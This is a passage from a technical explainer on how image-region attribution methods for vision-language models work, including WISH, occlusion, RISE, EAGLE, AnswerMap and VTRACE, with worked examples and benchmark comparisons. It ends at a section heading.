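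$$\bar{G} = \sum_k A_k G_k, \qquad \Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j (G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

The sum for $\bar{G}$ runs over all image and text tokens, and the denominator accounts for the scaling up of the remaining weights.

To score a head, WISH includes in $R$ only the patches whose term $A_j(G_j - \bar{G})$ is positive. If it used the whole image, a strong positive contribution from the dog could cancel out a strong negative one from the lawn, and an important head would score near zero.

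Suppose a head gives weights of 0.2 and 0.1 to two patches and 0.7 to the text, with gradients of 5, 1 and 1. The attention-weighted average of the gradients is 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.8.

| Token | Attention | Gradient | Attention × (gradient − 1.8) | Attention without patch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Patch 2 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.08 | 0.125 |
| Text | 0.7 | 1 | −0.56 | 0.875 |

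Only the first patch has a positive term, so the head scores 0.64 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. Removing the patch by hand gives the same number. The other two weights are divided by 1 − 0.2 and become 0.125 and 0.875, so the average gradient falls from 1.8 to 1.0, a drop of 0.8.

The match is exact because this calculation holds the gradients fixed. In a real model, they can shift when the attention changes. Wahba and colleagues checked the linear estimate by blocking each head in turn and recomputing the layer logit for about 1,000 object words per model. The median rank correlation between the estimated and measured falls in the logit was at least 0.999 in all six models.

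The estimate doesn't always save much time either. For a single word, the real knockouts took only 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the estimate, not counting the initial run that both need. For batches of 1,024 words, they took 11 to 13 times as long.

WISH differs from DEX-AR on heads that barely attend to the image. If a head has an attention weight of 0.001 on a patch with a gradient of 50, and gradients of 1 everywhere else, DEX-AR gives the head a weight of 49, compared with 4 for the head in the table. Its WISH score is about 0.05, compared with 0.8.

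### From head scores to a heatmap

WISH sorts the heads by score and keeps those up to the knee of the curve, where the scores stop falling steeply and level off. To find the knee, it rescales the ranks and the scores to run between 0 and 1, draws a straight line from the first head to the last, and picks the head where the curve is farthest below the line. With five heads that score 11, 7, 3, 2 and 1, the rescaled scores are 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, while the line runs through 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The gap is largest at the third head, so WISH keeps the first three.

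The number of heads varies from word to word. It averaged between 57 and 100, depending on the model and dataset, out of 1,024 to 1,280 heads. WISH then builds the map in four steps:

1. For each selected head, take the gradients on the image tokens and replace negative values with zero.
2. Replace each patch's value with the median of the 3-by-3 window around it, which removes isolated spots.
3. At each patch, take a weighted median over the heads, in which higher-ranked heads count for more.
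4. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image.

In ablations on Pascal VOC, the full method had an IoU of 36.6%, averaged over the six models. Using every head with a positive score lowered it to 26.5%, and a random selection of the same size gave 17.4%. Leaving out the median filter lowered the IoU by 7.9 points, so the cleaning matters almost as much as the choice of heads. Always keeping the top 64 heads worked as well as using the knee to set the number, but the best fixed number differs between models.

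WISH uses the estimated knockout to select heads, but it sets each patch's brightness from gradients alone. In the example, the second patch has a positive value in the head's map because its gradient is 1, although the score formula predicts that blocking it would slightly raise the logit. A bright patch in the map is one where more attention would raise the word's logit, even if the selected heads read little from it.

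### Do the selected heads matter for the word?

Wahba and colleagues compared their ranking with five others. For each object word in a model's caption, they took the same number of heads from each ranking, blocked all the heads in each set from attending to any part of the image, and measured the word's log-probability in the final output.

Blocking WISH's heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.21 to 0.88 on Pascal VOC and 0.53 to 1.75 on COCO, depending on the model. A fall of 1.75 divides the probability by nearly 6. Blocking random heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04. WISH's heads had the largest effect for all six models on both datasets. On average, blocking the heads chosen by DEX-AR's weights had about two-thirds of that effect, and the other four rankings had at most 37%.

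WISH has an advantage here because it selects heads by the estimated effect of knocking them out, and the test also knocks heads out. The result still wasn't guaranteed, because the test blocks the heads together and measures the final output, while WISH scores each head separately at that head's own layer.

The researchers also built maps from the top 64 heads of each ranking. The table gives averages over the six models on Pascal VOC. The deletion score is a loss of log-probability, so higher is better.

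| Ranking | What it rewards | IoU (%) | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISH | Estimated effect of a knockout | 36.7 | 2.19 |
| DEX-AR weight | Larger gradients on image than on text | 30.3 | 1.89 |
| Spatial coherence | Similar gradients at neighbouring patches | 29.8 | 1.80 |
| Attention mass | Total attention on the image | 18.8 | 1.45 |
| Mask fit | Gradients inside the labelled outline | 41.3 | 2.07 |
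| Attention on mask | Attention inside the labelled outline | 16.7 | 1.31 |
| Random | Nothing | 17.5 | 1.03 |

The mask-fit ranking, which uses the object's outline, produced the best-looking maps but did worse than WISH on deletion. The most plausible maps were therefore not the most faithful, even within a single method. Maps from the heads with the most attention on the object located it no better than maps from random heads.

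That last result doesn't settle how much localisation heads matter for a generated word, though it seems to conflict with their success. None of the five rankings is the gaze score or the procedure Kang and colleagues used. They required heads to have compact attention as well as a lot of it, made the map from attention instead of gradients, and read that attention from the end of a given phrase.

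### How the maps compare with TAM and DEX-AR

The next table compares the finished maps. IoU (in percent) is measured on Pascal VOC for object words in the models' own captions. The last two columns give the deletion score on ImageNet, where the model had to predict a given class name.

| Model | Attention, IoU | DEX-AR, IoU | TAM, IoU | WISH, IoU | DEX-AR, deletion | WISH, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
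| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.2 | 40.5 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| BakLLaVA | 21.7 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 30.0 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 13.4 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 22.9 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 22.9 | 18.7 | 21.4 | 33.2 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 12.3 | 18.2 | 23.2 | 32.4 | 0.97 | 1.25 |

WISH had the highest IoU on all six models, though its lead over TAM, the corrected logit-lens map, was only 1.1 points with LLaVA-1.5. On COCO, TAM scored slightly higher than WISH with LLaVA-1.5 (35.7% against 35.0%). DEX-AR, TAM and WISH all scored much lower on the four newer models than on LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA. Raw attention did not clearly drop in the same way, and it beat both TAM and DEX-AR with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

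WISH beat both DEX-AR and TAM in 40 of 48 comparisons on deletion and insertion. Four of the other eight were on ImageNet, where DEX-AR did better on deletion with three models and TAM did better on insertion with LLaVA-1.5. The remaining four were with GLM-4.6V-Flash, where DEX-AR did better in three and tied with WISH in one. WISH did best on words that the models had chosen themselves in captions, and worst on class names that the researchers supplied.

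WISH also didn't have the largest share of the map's total score inside the object. With LLaVA-1.5 on Pascal VOC, its share was 51.0%, compared with 57.2% for TAM. WISH's maps cover more of the object but extend further past its edges. WISH took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long per word because, unlike TAM, it needs gradients.

The maps can help diagnose errors. LLaVA-1.5 described "a pie tin with a knife in it" when the picture showed scissors, and WISH's map for "knife" marked the scissors. This suggests that the model misidentified the scissors rather than hallucinating an object, though only editing the picture would confirm this. Wahba and colleagues also report that maps for words such as "a" often mark the object that the next noun will name.

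### What the head scores miss

WISH's score describes one head in one layer. If two heads in different layers both supply evidence for "dog", both can score highly, even though the model might still produce "dog" if either one were removed, because later layers can compensate.

When Wahba and colleagues ranked heads by the actual fall in the word's final log-probability, the maps got worse, with IoU dropping by 7.8 to 16.1 points depending on which patches they blocked. They point out that the final log-probability doesn't necessarily show where a head's evidence comes from. The layer logit is better for drawing maps, but it is a less direct measure of what the answer depended on.

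DEX-AR and WISH also measure only the information that the predicting position gets directly from the image. They leave out image information that arrives through a text token such as "grass", which relevance propagation would count. Both methods rescale each map to its own maximum, so the map can still look bright somewhere else without showing that the main evidence arrived through the text.

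## Changing the image and measuring the answer

Perturbation methods change the image and measure how the model's answer changes. If hiding the lawn lowers the probability of "green", the answer depended on the lawn, whatever route the information took through the model. Perturbation therefore also captures image information that arrives through a text token, which DEX-AR and WISH miss. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

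The experimenter keeps the original words and alters only the picture, as in ERCR's fixed-text test. A transformer computes the probability of every word in a fixed answer in a single run, so the same set of altered pictures can be used to test every word in a caption.

### Occlusion and random masks

The simplest version is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded an image classifier's output at each position. The score of region $j$ is the fall in the probability of the answer $y$ when the square covers it:

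$$m_j = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{-j})$$

Here $x$ is the picture and $x_{-j}$ is the picture with region $j$ hidden. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the classifier's top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, so a map of that feature would have marked the wrong part.

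Occlusion takes one run of the model for each region and one for the original picture. An 8 by 8 grid needs 65 runs and a 16 by 16 grid needs 257. Overlapping squares need more runs. A 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so it needs 442 runs.

*RISE* hides many regions at once, in random combinations. It switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid into a mask with soft edges, and shifts the mask by a random amount. With $N$ masks $M_i$, the score of pixel $j$ is

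$$S_j \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_j]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x \odot M_i)\, M_i(j)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the picture by the mask pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the soft edges, this is simply the average prediction over all the masks that keep the pixel visible.

The method used 4,000 masks per picture for one image classifier and 8,000 for another, but some maps were still noisy, especially when the objects varied in size. The method also works for single words in a caption. For "A horse and carriage on a city street", it produced separate maps for "horse" and "carriage", and also one for "white", which wasn't in the caption.

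### Two dogs

Occlusion fails on the earlier photograph of two dogs because either dog is enough for the answer. Suppose the dogs are on a lawn, and the probability of "dog" is 0.95 if at least one is visible and 0.05 if neither is. Covering one dog leaves the probability at 0.95, so each dog scores 0, the same as the lawn.

A gradient can also be zero for an input that contributes to the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient for each is zero.

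Random masks do better because some of them hide both dogs. Suppose each dog and the lawn are visible in half the masks, independently of one another. The average prediction is 0.95 over the masks that keep the first dog and about 0.73 over the masks that keep the lawn, since a quarter of those show no dog. The map marks both dogs, but they score only modestly higher than the lawn.

Another approach is to search for the smallest region that is enough for the answer. If an image shows two dogs and either is enough, the search finds one and stops. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested such a search on inputs with two patches, either of which was enough for the full prediction, and the search generally returned only one of them.

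More than one part of an image is often enough to support the same answer, at least in image classifiers. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) looked for minimal sets of patches, where each set was enough on its own for a confident classification. It found about two sets per image when they couldn't overlap, and about five when they could share one patch. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports cases in which a small patch was enough to classify the object, yet removing it didn't lower the classifier's confidence.

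So a map needs to measure both sufficiency and necessity. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, define them for any set of regions $S$ out of all the regions $U$:

$$\text{Suff}(S) = p(y \mid x_S), \qquad \text{Nec}(S) = 1 - p(y \mid x_{U \setminus S})$$

Here $x_S$ shows only the regions in $S$, and $x_{U \setminus S}$ shows everything else. For the two dogs, the scores are:

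| Regions in $S$ | Sufficiency | Necessity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Lawn | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| First dog and lawn | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Both dogs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

In an image of two dogs on a lawn, a necessity score alone doesn't distinguish either dog from the lawn. A sufficiency score alone is enough to locate one dog, but it doesn't increase when the second is added. The sum of the two scores is highest for the region containing both dogs.

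### EAGLE: searching for the evidence

EAGLE, the method that Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) present in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, uses this sum to rank all the regions of a picture. It has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are small irregular regions of similar colour. The main setting uses 64.
2. Compute the sum of sufficiency and necessity for each region by itself, and keep the region with the highest sum.
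3. Try adding each remaining region to the ones already kept, and keep the addition that gives the highest sum.
4. Repeat until every region has a place in the order.

For an answer of several words, EAGLE adds up the scores of the chosen tokens. In the two-dog picture, it picks one dog first, because each dog scores 1.00 and the lawn scores 0.10. It then picks the other dog, because the two dogs together score 1.90, while one dog and the lawn together score 1.00.

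The heatmap may be misleading even though the regions are in the right order. In the published algorithm, the first region is the brightest, and each later region is darker than the one before it by the amount that the score changed. The second dog changes the score by 0.90, so it is much darker than the first. The lawn doesn't change the score, so it is as dark as the second dog. Looking at the order of the regions as well as the colours can help a user see redundant evidence.

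Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE with LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and InternVL3.5. The models captioned COCO photographs, answered questions about photographs from the MMVP benchmark, and answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. The next table gives results for single object words in COCO captions. IGOS++ uses gradients to optimise a mask, and TAM is the corrected logit-lens map. "Point in box" is the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the object's labelled box.

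| Model | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Point in box | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TAM | 0.386 | 0.416 | 18.2% | 1.7 s |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | IGOS++ | 0.409 | 0.381 | 66.2% | 33.5 s |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | EAGLE | 0.640 | 0.205 | 80.5% | 283.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 53.7% | 4.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | IGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67.3% | 53.1 s |
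| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 77.9% | 435.6 s |

The insertion and deletion scores favour EAGLE because its search directly optimises them. Sufficiency is the probability that insertion tracks, and necessity is 1 minus the probability that deletion tracks. The last test is better evidence because the search never uses the boxes. TAM's low score with LLaVA-1.5 is hard to reconcile with the results of Wahba and colleagues, whose TAM maps outlined objects better with that model than with newer ones. The two papers used different photographs and measures, which may explain part of the difference.

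EAGLE's lead was smaller on questions than on captions. For whole answers from LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, EAGLE's insertion score was 0.796, compared with 0.776 for the best older method. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to answers that rely more on reasoning and language habits than on the picture.

The main drawback is time. Ordering 64 regions means trying 64 candidates in the first round, 63 in the second and so on, for a total of 2,080. Each candidate needs two runs, one for sufficiency and one for necessity, so the search takes 4,160 runs. Gu and colleagues counted about 4,100 to 4,250 runs per picture for this kind of search on two VLMs. EAGLE took between 3 and 13 minutes to make a full map, depending on the model and task. But because it computes no gradients, it used at most about 18 GB of GPU memory, while IGOS++ needed up to 97 GB.

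Adding one region at a time can also miss evidence that works only in combination. Suppose a picture contains two identical stop signs, each split between two regions. No single region is enough to read a sign, and removing any one region leaves the other sign intact, so there is no basis for choosing the first region. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, therefore searches for whole sets of a fixed size. It scores many random sets, keeps the best ones, and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next round.

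They tested the sets on questions about whether an object was present, using only questions that a VLM had answered wrongly. Applying a single TRACE mask corrected 94.4% of the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.0% of those of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Finding a TRACE mask took 16 to 22 seconds on average. IGOS++ corrected 70% to 73%, even with a sequence of masks to choose from. But TRACE tries many masks to find one that raises the probability of the correct answer, and these questions have only two possible answers. The result shows that such a mask usually exists, but it doesn't show why the model was wrong.

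In one case, Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard because of a surfboard in the picture. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly covered by a fork but recognised it after they removed the head of the fork. The picture therefore contained enough evidence of the spoon, and the fork had interfered with recognising it.

### Picture or language habit

EAGLE also estimates how much each word depends on the picture at all. An obvious way to do this is to compare the word's probability with the full picture and with none. But as regions return, the probability can rise and then fall again, so the two ends may match even though the picture had an effect. Chen and colleagues instead follow the whole sequence. If $p_r$ is the probability of the word once the first $r$ regions are visible, its influence score is

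$$I = \sum_{r} \left(p_r - \min_j p_j\right)$$

With four regions, "green" might have probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. The lowest is 0.2, so the score is 0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.9. The word "of" might have probabilities between 0.95 and 0.96 and a score of about 0.01, which suggests that the model predicts it from the surrounding text.

The formula misses the effect of the first region, because the sum starts with that region already visible. If the first region raises the probability of "green" from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability then stays there, every term is zero. The word would look like a language habit even though it depends on the picture. Including the blank picture in the sequence would fix this. The algorithm in the paper's supplement instead measures how far each probability is below the highest one, which gives different scores but misses the same effect.

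### AnswerMap: asking about strips

The strip questions in *AnswerMap* need far fewer runs. The method cuts the picture into $K$ horizontal strips and $K$ vertical strips and asks about each one separately. It doesn't use the text that the model generates. It takes the logits for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply and converts them into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(z_{\text{no}})}, \qquad M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

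The score of a cell is the "yes" probability of its row multiplied by that of its column. Suppose a picture has two rows with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and two columns with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8:

| | Left column (0.2) | Right column (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Top row (0.9) | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Bottom row (0.1) | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The map places the object in the top right. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs this way, compared with 65 for occlusion.

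The method also avoids the redundancy problem, because one dog can't make up for the loss of the other when the model is given only a strip. If the two dogs are side by side in the top row, the rows score 0.9 and 0.1, both columns score 0.9, and the map correctly gives the two top cells a score of 0.81.

The method fails when the dogs are on a diagonal, with one in the top left and the other in the bottom right. Every row and every column then contains a dog. If each strip has a "yes" probability of 0.9, all four cells score 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), and the map shows two dogs that don't exist. The paper acknowledges this limit. The answers show which rows and columns contain the object, but not which of the cells where they cross contain it. Four more runs, each showing the model one cell alone, would identify the cells that contain dogs.

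The number of strips matters too. Wide strips give a coarse map, while thin ones cut objects into pieces that the model can't recognise. At the location the model pointed to, the map's value was 1.46 standard deviations above the map's average with six strips each way, 1.14 with eight and 0.22 with forty.

They got a slightly better result, 1.50, by combining a 3 by 3 map with a 5 by 5 map. Together the two maps also take 16 runs, and multiplying them divides each side of the picture into seven intervals. But the combined map is still a product of rows and columns, so it can't remove the false dogs.

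Since AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of two words, the researchers could also run it on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol through its public interface.

### How AnswerMap compares

The paper compares the maps in two tests, mainly with the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B. The agreement test uses 800 descriptions of objects from RefCOCOg. The model points to the described object, and the test measures AUC, the probability that the cell containing this point scores higher than a random cell (chance is 0.5). The deletion test, described earlier, greys out the highest-scoring eighth of the image for each of 400 TextVQA questions about text in photographs.

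| Map | Agreement, AUC | Correct answers changed by deletion | Runs per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.853 | 53.4% | 16 |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 1 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.656 | 36.8% | 1, plus gradients |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 65 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 1 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | none |

AnswerMap's two figures in the table come from different versions. The AUC of 0.853 is from the combined 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 map, while the plain 8 by 8 map scored 0.824. Deletion guided by the 8 by 8 map changed 53.4% of the answers, the figure in the table, compared with 52.3% for the combined map. TAM ran under different conditions because it can only explain a word the model has generated. The attention row averages all the heads in a layer, so the table doesn't show how well a calibrated selection of heads would do.

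Agreement measures whether a map matches the location the model gives when asked directly. AnswerMap's strips involve nearly the same question, so a high score is less surprising for AnswerMap than for the other methods. The test doesn't check whether the object is there, or whether an answer depended on it. Attention scored below chance because most of its weight was on sinks, which hardly moved when the query changed.

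Deletion does measure dependence, specifically whether the marked cells were necessary for the answer. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is small here, and it nearly disappears with other models. With Qwen3-VL-30B, deleting the cells marked by AnswerMap changed 45.8% of the answers, compared with 45.0% for occlusion. With InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 50.4% and 50.0%. AnswerMap's clearest advantage is therefore its speed. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it takes 0.4 seconds per map, compared with 1.8 seconds for occlusion.

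On GQA, whose questions are about objects and their relations, deleting AnswerMap's region changed only 22.4% of the correct answers, compared with 18.2% for occlusion and 4.5% for a random region. The other answers may have stayed the same because the image contained redundant evidence, because the model guessed from the rest of the scene, or because the map missed the evidence.

### Unfamiliar images

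A common objection to perturbation is that models rarely see pictures with grey holes in training, so a wrong answer may be a reaction to the hole. Masks can also add false evidence. *RISE* warns that if a test restores an oval region on a plain background, a classifier may call it a balloon. EAGLE is especially vulnerable to this problem because its search begins with pictures that show only one of 64 regions.

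*AnswerMap* addresses the objection with control experiments. If grey patches alone confused the model, greying out random cells would change as many answers as greying out the marked ones. Greying out random cells changed 8.2% of the answers, and only 3.3% when they avoided every region that any method had marked. Blurring AnswerMap's cells changed 54.0%, almost the same as greying them out. These controls are convincing for the deletion test, though blur may work so well here mainly because it makes text unreadable. *RISE*, by contrast, found that a good classifier could usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

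The strips are unfamiliar images too, so the researchers checked where the map's pattern comes from. When they cut the strips from a blank picture, the map was flat and its AUC was exactly 0.5, which is chance. When they used a different photograph, the AUC was 0.475, close to chance. The position of the bright cells therefore comes from the content of the strips, not the wording of the query.

### Recognising something is not the same as using it

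AnswerMap may also fail to show which part of the picture led to the model's answer to the original question. A strip question only tests whether the model can recognise something in part of the picture. The method never uses the original answer, so the map would look the same if the model had answered differently.

The paper responds mainly with its deletion test, in which removing the marked cells often changes the answer. To separate questions that need the picture from those that don't, the researchers greyed out the whole picture and noted which correct answers changed. Deleting the marked cells changed 57.4% of the answers to questions that needed the picture and 22.0% of the answers to the others. For those other questions, deleting random cells changed 2.4% of the answers.

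The 22.0% is odd, because the model had also given these answers without the image. Partly hidden text may mislead a model that would otherwise have guessed correctly. If so, a changed answer doesn't always mean that the original relied on the deleted cells.

When the model wrongly answered that an object was present, greying out the marked cells reversed the answer in 69.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for random cells. Something in the picture apparently prompted most of these errors, as the surfboard did in EAGLE's example. The map's highest value was also usually lower for absent objects than for real ones, and separated the two with an AUC of 0.833.

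The researchers then gave the model a close-up of the marked region along with the full picture. On a set of 500 questions, this corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers, while a close-up of a random region corrected 38%. Both kinds of close-up also made some correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4% with the marked region and fell to 89.0% with a random one, so the map helped only slightly.

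The paper's data also support the objection. The highest value in the map didn't predict whether an answer needed the picture (AUC 0.49). If a model says a lawn is green only because grass usually is, AnswerMap will still mark the lawn, since the model recognises grass in those strips.

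## Tracing image evidence through a long answer

Many VLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a man in uniform, writes that he is wearing a cap with a badge, and a few lines later answers "police officer". By then it can get the cap and the badge from its own text. A map of the image regions that the answer draws on directly, such as WISH's, may therefore not highlight the cap, even though the answer depended on it.

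*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this kind. The decisive patch, on an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 by its direct contribution to the answer. Following the strongest path through the generated words raised it to 51st, and summing all the paths, as the paper's method VTRACE does, raised it to 2nd.

The problem also occurs in text-only models. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B questions whose answers were scattered through a long text, then attributed its final answers using the existing method AttnLRP. The model's own reasoning received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The tenth of input tokens with the highest attribution contained 26% of the key tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first.

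### What the earlier methods trace

Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, follows attention through the layers. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

$$\tilde{A}^{\ell} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} A^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2} I\right)\tilde{A}^{\ell-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{0} = I$$

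The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results. In a small text classifier, rollout raised the rank correlation between last-layer attention and the effect of blanking out each word from 0.29 to 0.71. That classifier had no causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that a mask would bias rollout towards the first tokens. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a generative multimodal model and found large artifacts at the last two image patches. Rollout also ignores the model's output probabilities.

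AttnLRP works backwards from the logit of one word. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which splits the logit among the parts of each layer so that the shares always add up to the logit (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). If two tokens contribute 6 and 4 to a logit of 10, the method assigns them those amounts, then divides each amount among the parts of the layer below. AttnLRP needs a separate backward pass for every word it explains.

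Information flow routes (IFR), from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also work backwards, keeping only the important connections. A token's state $y$ is a sum of vectors from attention, the feed-forward network and the residual connection. The importance of one of these vectors, $z$, depends on how much of $y$ it accounts for:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\left(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\right)$$

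Here $\|y\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $y$. If $y = (3, 1)$ is the sum of $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, the proximities are 2 and 0, so the first vector gets all the credit. The method treats the attention weights as constants and doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

When a model processes its finished response, every generated word is an input, just like the question. AttnLRP can therefore assign credit to the word "cap" without tracing it back to whatever made the model write that word.

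FlashTrace, the method by Pan and colleagues, first scores the whole context for its contribution to the answer, using IFR's proximity measure. It then takes the reasoning words as the new target, weighted by their scores, and scores the context again. If the first round gives 0.02 to a patch and 0.9 to the reasoning, and the second gives the patch 0.3, the patch's total is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.29. Pan and colleagues normally use one extra round. In their test on a set of multi-step questions, tracing every reasoning word separately gave a slightly better deletion score than FlashTrace (0.116 against 0.128, where lower is better) but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

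### VTRACE step 1: scoring pairs of tokens

VTRACE first scores how much each token contributes to each later one. Let $f_i^{\ell,h}$ be the vector that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ would output if all its attention went to token $i$. VTRACE subtracts the average of these vectors over all input tokens of the same modality, meaning all image tokens or all prompt tokens, which gives $\tilde{f}_i^{\ell,h}$. It then measures how far the result points in the same direction as $\Delta_j^\ell$, the update that attention adds to token $j$:

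$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell} \frac{\max\left(0,\; \sum_h A^{\ell,h}_{j,i}\; \tilde{f}_i^{\ell,h} \cdot \Delta_j^{\ell}\right)}{\|\Delta_j^{\ell}\|}$$

Suppose three patches have the vectors (5, 2), (5, −1) and (5, −1), with equal attention, and the update points in the direction (0.8, 0.6). Without the subtraction they score 5.2, 3.4 and 3.4, so all three look important. Subtracting the average vector, (5, 0), leaves scores of 1.2, 0 and 0.

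The subtraction removes what the patches have in common, which is sometimes the evidence. If a lawn fills the whole photograph, every patch may carry the same information about the color green, and VTRACE discards much of it.

### VTRACE step 2: adding up the paths

VTRACE divides all the pair scores by the largest one to get $\widehat{W}$. The product of the scores along a path gives the path's strength, and a factor $\gamma$ for each link can make longer paths count for less. The sum over all paths has a closed form:

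$$R = \sum_{n=1}^{T-1} \left(\gamma \widehat{W}\right)^n = (I - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - I$$

Here $n$ is the number of links in a path and $T$ is the number of tokens. The series ends because links only run forwards, so no path can have more than $T - 1$ links. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, had used a similar closed form for text models.

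For example, let $\gamma = 0.5$, with link scores of 0.5 from a patch to the word "badge", 1.0 from "badge" to the answer, and 0.1 from the patch straight to the answer. The two routes give

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5^2 \times 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175$$

The route through "badge" supplies about 71% of the total. With $\gamma = 1$, VTRACE's default, the total is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and its share rises to 83%.

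Path sums can also grow simply because there are many paths. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* that the shape of an attention graph can amplify or weaken a token's influence regardless of meaning. If every link has a score of 0.1 and $\gamma = 1$, a token with 100 others between it and the answer gets a path sum of $0.1 \times 1.1^{100}$, or about 1,378, while the token next to the answer gets 0.1. Their method, FlowTracer, prevents this by rescaling each token's outgoing links to sum to 1.

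VTRACE instead multiplies a token's outgoing sum by 1 plus its incoming sum:

$$u_r = \left(1 + \sum_{i<r} R_{ir}\right) \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} R_{rj}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answer tokens to explain. In the example with equal links, this cancels the advantage of early tokens exactly, because later tokens have more incoming paths. But it also changes what the map shows. A patch now gets credit for paths that start elsewhere and pass through it, so a patch of sky that collected information about the cap could be bright.

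### VTRACE step 3: balancing image and text

Existing methods tend to rank text above the image. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a photograph, neither IFR nor FlashTrace had any image patches in its top ten tokens, many of which were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. Seven of VTRACE's top ten were image patches.

To set the balance, VTRACE replaces the image, the prompt text or both with padding and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. It then splits the total fall with Shapley values, which average over the two orders in which the modalities could be added. Suppose the falls are 2 for the image, 4 for the text and 5 for both. The image is worth 2 if it comes first and 5 − 4 = 1 if it comes second, and the text is worth 4 or 5 − 2 = 3:

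$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \frac{2 + 1}{2} = 1.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{text}} = \frac{4 + 3}{2} = 3.5$$

The image's share is therefore 1.5 / 5 = 30%. If the image tokens' scores add up to 1 and the text tokens' to 9, VTRACE multiplies every image score by about 3.86, which gives the image 30% of the new total. If any quantity in this calculation is zero or negative, VTRACE keeps the original scores.

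All patches get the same factor, so this step can't change an ordinary heatmap of the image. It matters only when patches and words are ranked together.

### Results on six benchmarks

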